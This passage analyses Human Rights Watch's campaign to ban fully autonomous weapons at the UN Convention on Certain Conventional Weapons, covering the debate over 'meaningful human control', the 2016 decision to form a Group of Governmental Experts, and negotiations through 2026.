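HRW looked for precedents to show that such a requirement would not be new. The best one concerns mines. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. It therefore bans a Claymore mine, which fires fragments in one direction, if a tripwire triggers it but not if a soldier does.

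The mine treaty is a better answer to Crootof than the blinding-laser ban. It treats the same device differently depending on whether a human decides when it goes off, so states have already agreed to a ban that depends on how a weapon operates. But they agreed to it after landmines had killed and injured civilians for decades, so the treaty does not show that states would accept such a ban before a weapon had caused harm.

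The other precedents are weaker. HRW points out that UN bodies condemned chemical and biological weapons partly because nobody could control their effects. That concern was about where a gas or a disease spreads after release, whereas an autonomous weapon might choose its own target and destroy only that target.

HRW also cites the rules on when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for violations by the Nicaraguan contras because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. HRW likes the court's focus on specific operations and finds a similar idea in command responsibility. But these rules determine when someone is responsible for what other people do, and provide little guidance on how closely a soldier must supervise a machine.

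Environmental law requires states to "prevent, reduce and control" pollution of the sea. They can do this through legislation, monitoring and enforcement, a much looser form of control than having a person decide on every attack.

### Does requiring control amount to a ban?

Human Rights Watch (2016) said in its press release that a requirement of meaningful human control "would in effect prohibit" fully autonomous weapons. This follows because HRW defines such weapons as lacking that control. Wareham had argued in legal terms the year before that "the result is the same" whether states are forbidden to do something under a ban or obliged to do something under a control requirement.

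The equivalence holds for using the weapons, but HRW also wanted to ban their development and production, which a rule about control during attacks would not necessarily stop. A government could also accept the standard without accepting even a temporary ban. In April 2016, the Netherlands announced that it did not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but could not support a moratorium.

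The result also depends on what "meaningful" means. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told the third meeting that control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the objective and context, timely human judgement and action, and a system of accountability. Jai Galliott, an Australian academic, argued at the same meeting that humans could have meaningful control without taking part in the decision to use lethal force. A treaty based on Galliott's interpretation would allow much of what HRW wanted to prohibit.

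HRW made meaningful human control look somewhat more popular than it was. It counted at least nine states that referred to human control in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. The 2015 list includes France, India and Israel, which had criticised the phrase or saw no need for the requirement. HRW's narrower count, of at least a dozen states that had said human control over weapons was necessary, is better evidence of support. China had warned in 2015 against assuming that silent states were in favour.

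### Judgment, compliance and weapons already in use

The United States objected to both "meaningful" and "control". Meier (2016) called the phrase "meaningful human control" subjective and hard to understand in the US opening statement on 11 April, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*. The US delegation preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", because people shape how a weapon behaves throughout its development and use, not only when it engages a target. Israel likewise held that human judgment was already part of designing, testing and deploying weapons.

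The US and HRW really disagreed about when a human must decide, since "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful". Under the US approach, engineers and commanders might exercise enough judgement before the weapon is launched. HRW wanted a person to control each attack, and thought "control" was more likely than "judgment" to ensure that someone could reverse the machine's decision. Thomas Nash of Article 36 tried to narrow the difference by saying, in *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (Nash, 2016), that human judgement implies at least some human control.

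France had called meaningful human control "too vague" in 2015 and suggested looking at autonomy and predictability instead. India said its doubts about the concept had deepened. Pakistan was "equally confused" by the phrase, even though it wanted a ban.

Switzerland said in 2015 that words like "meaningful" and "appropriate" had "no meaning by themselves". For the 2016 meeting it proposed a "compliance-based approach" of starting from the requirements of humanitarian law and asking how a weapon could meet them. Its working definition covered weapons that carry out tasks governed by that law in "partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force". Switzerland thought it too early to separate acceptable from unacceptable systems or to adopt a ban. Canada and New Zealand welcomed its approach, and Russia called the definition interesting.

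The Swiss approach was closer to HRW's position than it may sound. In *Laws for LAWS*, Acheson (2016) quotes the Swiss paper as saying it was "difficult today to conceive" of an autonomous weapon that could reliably obey the law without any human control. The word "today" matters because, if legal compliance is the test, better technology might eventually pass it, whereas HRW's moral objection would remain.

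Governments also worried about weapons they already had. Meier said homing torpedoes and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which the United States uses against incoming missiles and aircraft, were not lethal autonomous weapons and were outside the discussion. The United Kingdom also wanted to leave out "existing highly automated weapons". It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could understand what a commander intends and why, and had said in 2015 that such systems "may never exist". A ban based on that definition would cover almost no weapons likely to be built soon.

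HRW's standard of meaningful human control could also cover existing defensive systems. The United Kingdom said in 2015 that some of these systems can run in an automatic mode, but that a person always sets the parameters. If setting parameters counts as meaningful control, these systems would be lawful, and so might many systems with greater autonomy. If a person must approve every shot, states would have to change how they use existing defences or write an exception for them. HRW did not say in its memorandum how it would treat these defences.

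### The recommendations of 15 April 2016

States did not set up the GGE that HRW requested in November 2015. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) reports that states held "widely divergent views" at that month's annual meeting but agreed to another week of expert talks. The new mandate, which UNODA reproduces, allowed participants to agree on "recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference. Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who presided over the annual meeting, secured agreement to this clause.

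According to Wareham, Biontino circulated a first draft of the recommendations on Tuesday 12 April, while NGOs were making their opening statements, and held three rounds of informal consultations between Wednesday and Friday. The consultations were off the record, but campaigners could attend. At the first one, Wareham asked states to keep clear language on human control. Biontino issued three drafts before states accepted a fourth late on Friday afternoon.

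The agreed text affirms the "critical importance" of views on "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, but does not mention meaningful human control. Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment. The wording took "appropriate" from the American phrase and replaced both "control" and "judgment" with "involvement", which is weaker because a person can be involved in an attack without being able to stop it. This kept the subject on the agenda without committing anyone to HRW's standard.

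The recommendation on a GGE was just as cautious. It said that states at the Review Conference "may decide to establish" one, open to all, to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". The group would identify the characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons systems and draw up a working definition. It would also consider compliance with humanitarian law, ethical questions, arms races and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Many delegations wanted it to meet for about six weeks over 2017 and 2018, but they left the length for later consultations.

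Wareham welcomed the prospect of a formal group but called the recommendations unambitious. Five more states (Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua) had called for a ban during the week, bringing the campaign's total to fourteen, but the recommendations did not mention negotiating one. They did not rule one out either, and they left states free to discuss the weapons in other forums.

In the opening debate most states had supported a GGE and none had spoken against it. By Friday some had reservations. China said it was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. India accepted a reference to weapons reviews once the others had added "in the context of LAWS". Russia did not block the recommendations, but described them as "informal", said they would not prejudge the Review Conference's decision, and called more formal discussions "premature".

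## The Fifth Review Conference: the decision to create a formal group, and what followed

By April 2016 the campaign had been asking for a formal group for almost two years. On the last day of the first Geneva meeting, Wareham called for a GGE and for "perhaps four weeks instead of four days" of talks (*Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, 2014). States twice renewed the informal talks instead, and the April 2016 recommendations left the decision on a GGE to the Review Conference in December.

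### The preparatory meeting

Delegates met in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September to prepare for the conference. Goose told them in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons* that the weakest part of the recommendations was that the group would only come up with "options". He said everyone already knew the options and could write them down in an hour or two. He asked for four weeks of talks in 2017 as a "pre-negotiations phase", formal negotiations from 2018, and a finished treaty one or two years later. HRW wanted the treaty to be a new Protocol VI that would either ban the weapons or oblige states to keep meaningful human control over each attack.

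The campaign asked for less than HRW did. In *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Wareham recalled the wide support in April for six weeks of GGE meetings over 2017 and 2018, and hoped that states would accept the recommendation in December. She did not mention a protocol or a date for negotiations. Counting five days to a week, the campaign was backing 30 days over two years, while HRW wanted 20 days in the first year alone.

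Goose also named some unexpected allies. In evidence to the British Parliament in June, the AI company Google DeepMind had called for a preemptive ban. A week before the meeting, General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, had described human control over the final decision to use a weapon as "a fairly bright line". Goose counted Selva as a supporter of a treaty, but American diplomats at the preparatory meeting were not ready to support even a formal group.

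Roele (2016), writing in *CCW Report* for Reaching Critical Will, names 27 states that explicitly endorsed a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), along with the European Union, the ICRC and HRW. India was vaguer, supporting "continued consideration" of the subject. The United States thought a formal group premature and wanted more informal talks first. Russia was also cautious, saying that the weapons had no standard definition and that none were in operation. It later reminded the meeting that the GGE was only a recommendation.

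The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' year-end account, *Moving forward in 2016*, instead names Russia as the only country that explicitly said no to a formal process and includes the United States among the supporters. Both accounts can be true if the Americans changed their minds by December, or if doubts about timing do not count as a refusal. But Russia was less isolated in September than the campaign's version suggests. Roele's account has some credibility on this point because Reaching Critical Will belongs to one of the campaign's founding organisations and had no obvious reason to report doubts from a second country.

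### Wareham in Moscow

Russia had called formal talks "premature" in April and kept to that position. On 29 September Wareham went to Moscow to argue against it at a conference of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank. Wareham (2016), in *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies*, said that HRW had identified six countries in 2012 as pursuing autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By Roele's list, all but Russia and the United States had endorsed the GGE a few weeks before the talk.

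Wareham answered the point about definitions as HRW had in 2015, by saying that negotiators settle them last. She added that this is because what a treaty has to define depends on whether states mean to ban something or only restrict it. She could have replied more simply that the April recommendations gave the GGE the job of drawing up a working definition, so creating the group was a way to address the lack of one.

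The weapons did not exist yet, but Wareham thought that governments' assurances that they had "no plans" to build them would not last once a rival had them. She also reminded her hosts that Russia's delegation had told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that such machines could "significantly undermine" the international legal system's ability to keep order.

Wareham conceded that a formal group might raise expectations of an outcome, but saw "no harm and many benefits in this modest step forward". The rest of her talk would have done little to reassure governments that did not want a treaty. She wished states would instruct the group to start drafting a protocol, and noted that the blinding-laser ban had taken less than two years to negotiate. She also said that if the Review Conference failed to continue the work in a substantial way, another route to a ban would be to take the matter to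 a different forum.

### The decision of 16 December 2016

HRW and the Harvard clinic published *Making the Case* that December. The 49-page report, which succeeded a shorter 2014 handout called "12 Key Arguments", rebuts 16 arguments against a ban.

When the Review Conference opened on 12 December, Human Rights Watch told delegates that a GGE was "the only credible outcome". It now asked for three to four weeks in 2017 and warned that "any less will likely doom the talks to unsatisfactory progress". It also wanted states to create the group with the expectation that formal negotiations would follow.

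States created the group on 16 December, in a decision reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). The group would be open to all states and hold two five-day sessions in 2017. The first would be in April if the money was available by 1 March, and otherwise in August. Amandeep Singh Gill, India's disarmament ambassador, would chair the group. Pakistan and China had asked in September for the chair to rotate between regions. The group had to adhere to the April recommendations, so its task was still to explore "options".

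| | What HRW or the campaign asked for | What states decided |
|---|---|---|
| Time in 2017 | Four weeks (HRW, September); three to four weeks (HRW, December) | Ten days |
| Time over 2017 and 2018 | Six weeks (campaign) | Ten days in 2017, and a year later ten more for 2018 |
| Task | Prepare for negotiations | Explore and agree on possible recommendations on options |
| Result | A Protocol VI banning the weapons | Left open |

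In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), states welcomed the discussions at the three informal meetings but only took note of the reports, which the chairs had submitted "under their own responsibility". The difference mattered to HRW because, according to Roele, Biontino's report on the third meeting recognised that "designating decisions of life and death to a machine is unacceptable". This is close to HRW's own moral objection, but states did not adopt it as their view.

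The same document also urges states to review the legality of new weapons. Britain, Sweden and the United States had defended such wording in September against Pakistan, Russia, India and China.

### Nineteen states for a ban

The campaign kept a list of states that had called for a ban. In May 2014 the list had five states: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. By the end of the April 2016 meeting, Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Ghana, Mexico, Nicaragua, the State of Palestine and Zimbabwe had joined them, bringing the total to 14. Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela brought it to 19 at the Review Conference.

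The list grew quickly but included none of the six countries that HRW had identified as pursuing the weapons. Three of the 19 countries on it could not take part in the CCW's consensus, because Egypt had signed the treaty without ratifying it and Ghana and Zimbabwe were only observers. The list therefore included at most 16 of the CCW's 123 parties.

China's position paper for the conference may have mattered more to HRW than several of these additions. According to the campaign, China saw "uncertainties" in how well existing law covered autonomous weapons, supported a legally binding instrument, and cited the blinding-laser protocol as a precedent. No other permanent member of the Security Council had gone so far. However, China did not join the list, and a binding instrument could regulate the weapons without prohibiting them.

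Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both presented the decision as progress. Human Rights Watch (2016) called it "a major step toward negotiations for a ban", four days after warning that less than three weeks of talks would probably not be enough. The campaign's *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) described the time granted as "the bare minimum". Reaching Critical Will's *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons* was harsher, saying that states had taken "the most minimal steps possible" on every issue before them.

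### Why Russia accepted, and how much credit HRW can take

The campaign's year-end account describes Russia's objections and Wareham's trip to Moscow, then reports that at the Review Conference "Russia relented". It does not explain why or offer evidence that the talk changed anyone's mind. The terms of the decision are a more likely explanation. The group could not negotiate, had only ten days in its first year, and would work under recommendations that Russia had already let through in April. Russia would also keep its veto over any further step. If it had refused, it would have blocked something that dozens of states wanted, when NGOs were already talking about taking the subject elsewhere.

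The campaign claimed credit more generally, writing on the day of the decision that governments had "heeded the call of civil society". The claim has some merit. HRW told the conference that, as far as it knew, no government or NGO had mentioned autonomous weapons at the previous Review Conference in 2011. The CCW took up the subject only after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Crootof, an outside critic, also considered civil society engagement a factor in favour of a ban.

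Heyns, whose 2013 report had started the debate among governments, also called for a ban in February 2016, in a joint report with another UN rapporteur. HRW had published first, but Heyns might have spoken out anyway.

The ICRC held its own expert meeting in March 2016, a month before states agreed on the recommendations, and twenty states attended, including Russia. It also endorsed the GGE at the preparatory meeting, before Wareham spoke. The ICRC had access to governments that a campaigning NGO could not easily match.

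The chairs had the most direct influence on the wording. Simon-Michel proposed the first mandate, and Biontino drafted the recommendation for a GGE. In December, HRW thanked both ambassadors for "guiding that progress". The campaign also credited Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, the president of the Review Conference, with bringing the conference to a successful conclusion.

Governments that opposed a ban had their own reasons to want a formal group. According to the campaign, Britain, France and the United States supported the GGE but wanted it to focus on sharing best practice and making weapons reviews more transparent. They could pursue that in the CCW and still veto a treaty, but could not count on a veto if the issue moved to another forum, as landmines and cluster munitions had. That the veto influenced them is an inference from their positions, though Roele reports that many states linked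 the CCW's credibility to its work on autonomous weapons.

One way to gauge HRW's own influence is to look at what it wanted that the chairs had not already proposed. It wanted more time than states granted, a mandate that went beyond options, and a commitment to negotiate, and it got none of these. Its second priority at the conference was incendiary weapons, and it asked states to set aside time in 2017 to discuss strengthening the protocol on them. States agreed only to put the protocol on the agenda of their next annual meeting. HRW had documented at least 18 incendiary attacks in Syria over nine weeks and attributed them to the joint Syrian-Russian operation. Russia argued that discussing the protocol would be counterproductive. HRW's evidence and persistence achieved little where a major military power objected and no chair had done preparatory work.

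HRW and its partners have a better claim to credit for the growth of the ban list and the number of governments that took part in the debate. The campaign counted 78 countries that had set out their views for the first time since 2013, twelve of them in 2016. Campaigners had visited capitals to encourage governments to do this, but the figures do not show whether those governments would have spoken anyway.

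### The group from 2017 to 2026

In November 2017 states gave the GGE ten more days for 2018, kept Gill as chair and required the group to adopt its report by consensus. Any state could therefore still veto what HRW sought, as the next Review Conference showed when governments failed on 17 December 2021 to agree to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers for frustrating a majority of countries, and Goose called the result "a wholly inadequate response".

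In November 2023, states gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page from Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research project. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) shows that the group still had to adhere to the April 2016 recommendations while doing so.

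The Netherlands took the chair and from 2024 presented successive versions of a "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 Automated Decision Research had counted more than 70 countries that agreed. The CCW's other processes were functioning poorly by then. According to Reaching Critical Will, the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for the following year.

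HRW now supported an approach broader than a ban. In a statement on 1 September 2026, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty welcomed the draft's emphasis on the role of humans and its combination of prohibitions and regulations, under which states would forbid some autonomous weapons and set rules for others.

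The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told the United Nations meeting that prepared the Seventh Review Conference. After nearly ten years, it had an agreed set of elements. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the report for not fully reflecting the progress made in the group, but still considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed both countries.

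The proposals for the Review Conference were much closer to what Goose had asked for in 2016. Seven countries from different regions suggested 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer of Peru then proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The campaign had backed the same amount, 30 days over two years, a decade earlier, but this time the days were for negotiating. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where no single state has a veto.

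Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act decisively at the conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Midway through the week the campaign, by now called simply Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. (This figure is not comparable with the 19 of 2016, who wanted a ban.)

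Løvold, who works for the NGO Lex International and favours binding rules, describes how the text changed behind closed doors. By Thursday evening delegates had put the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither.

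On 21 November states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether it would be a treaty or a political declaration (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Stanciuc wrote in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) that the CCW's parties, by then 128, would keep talking until 2028. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the CCW, the alternative Wareham had raised in Moscow ten years earlier.
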